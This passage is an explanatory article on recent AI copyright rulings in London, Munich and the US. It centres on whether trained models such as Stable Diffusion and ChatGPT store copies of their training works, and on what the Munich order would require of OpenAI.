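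This also helps with a question that Mark Lemley, a law professor who has represented Stability AI and Meta, raised with Reisner. He wasn't sure whether a model contains a copy of a book or only instructions for making one on request. The difference is smaller than it sounds, because a JPEG file is also a set of numbers from which software calculates a picture, and people still say that it contains the picture. A more practical test is how much of the book someone has to supply to get the rest out.

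In the London case, the photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI over its image generator, Stable Diffusion, and on 4 November the High Court rejected Getty's main copyright claim. Getty had already dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that Stability trained the model in Britain. It had also dropped its complaint about the model's output after Stability blocked the prompts in question, as SCL's *High Court issues eagerly-awaited judgment in Getty v Stability AI case* recounts. That left the question of whether the model itself was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country.

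The judge, Joanna Smith, held that an intangible thing like a model could be an infringing copy, but that Stable Diffusion wasn't one. She wrote that it "does not store or reproduce any Copyright Works" (quoted in TechnoLlama's *Getty Images v Stability AI*). Wiggin (2025) quotes the explanation that the model's weights, its parameters, are purely the product of "patterns and features" learned in training. Getty had argued that the model infringed as soon as it existed, because Stability had copied the pictures while building it. Smith called this argument "entirely misconceived".

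The court did not have to investigate whether the model contained any of Getty's pictures. Paul, Weiss' *Getty Images v Stability AI* notes that both sides agreed the weights store no visual information from the training images. In the Munich case, the parties disputed whether the model stored its training data.

| Case | Did the model contain copies? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| *Bartz v. Anthropic* | Assumed, not decided | Training was fair use even if it did |
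| *GEMA v. OpenAI* | Yes, of the disputed lyrics | ChatGPT reproduced them, and their tokens had very high probabilities |
| *Getty Images v. Stability AI* | No | Both sides agreed that the weights held no visual information |

The rulings are therefore easier to reconcile than the headlines. A language model can store nine famous lyrics almost exactly, while an image model can store nothing recognizable of most of its training pictures. But the images Reisner saw suggest that Getty's concession isn't true of every picture used to train Stable Diffusion, and another claimant whose photograph was memorized could contest it.

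Neither European ruling is necessarily final. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* lists the German case as pending at the Higher Regional Court, and its *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)* lists an appeal in the British one. If the Munich decision stands, it will be hard to obey. The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics of nine songs and to stop storing them on infrastructure in Germany, but OpenAI can't simply delete the lyrics from a model's parameters. A filter on ChatGPT's answers would keep the lyrics from users but leave them in the model, so OpenAI might have to retrain the model or run it outside Germany.
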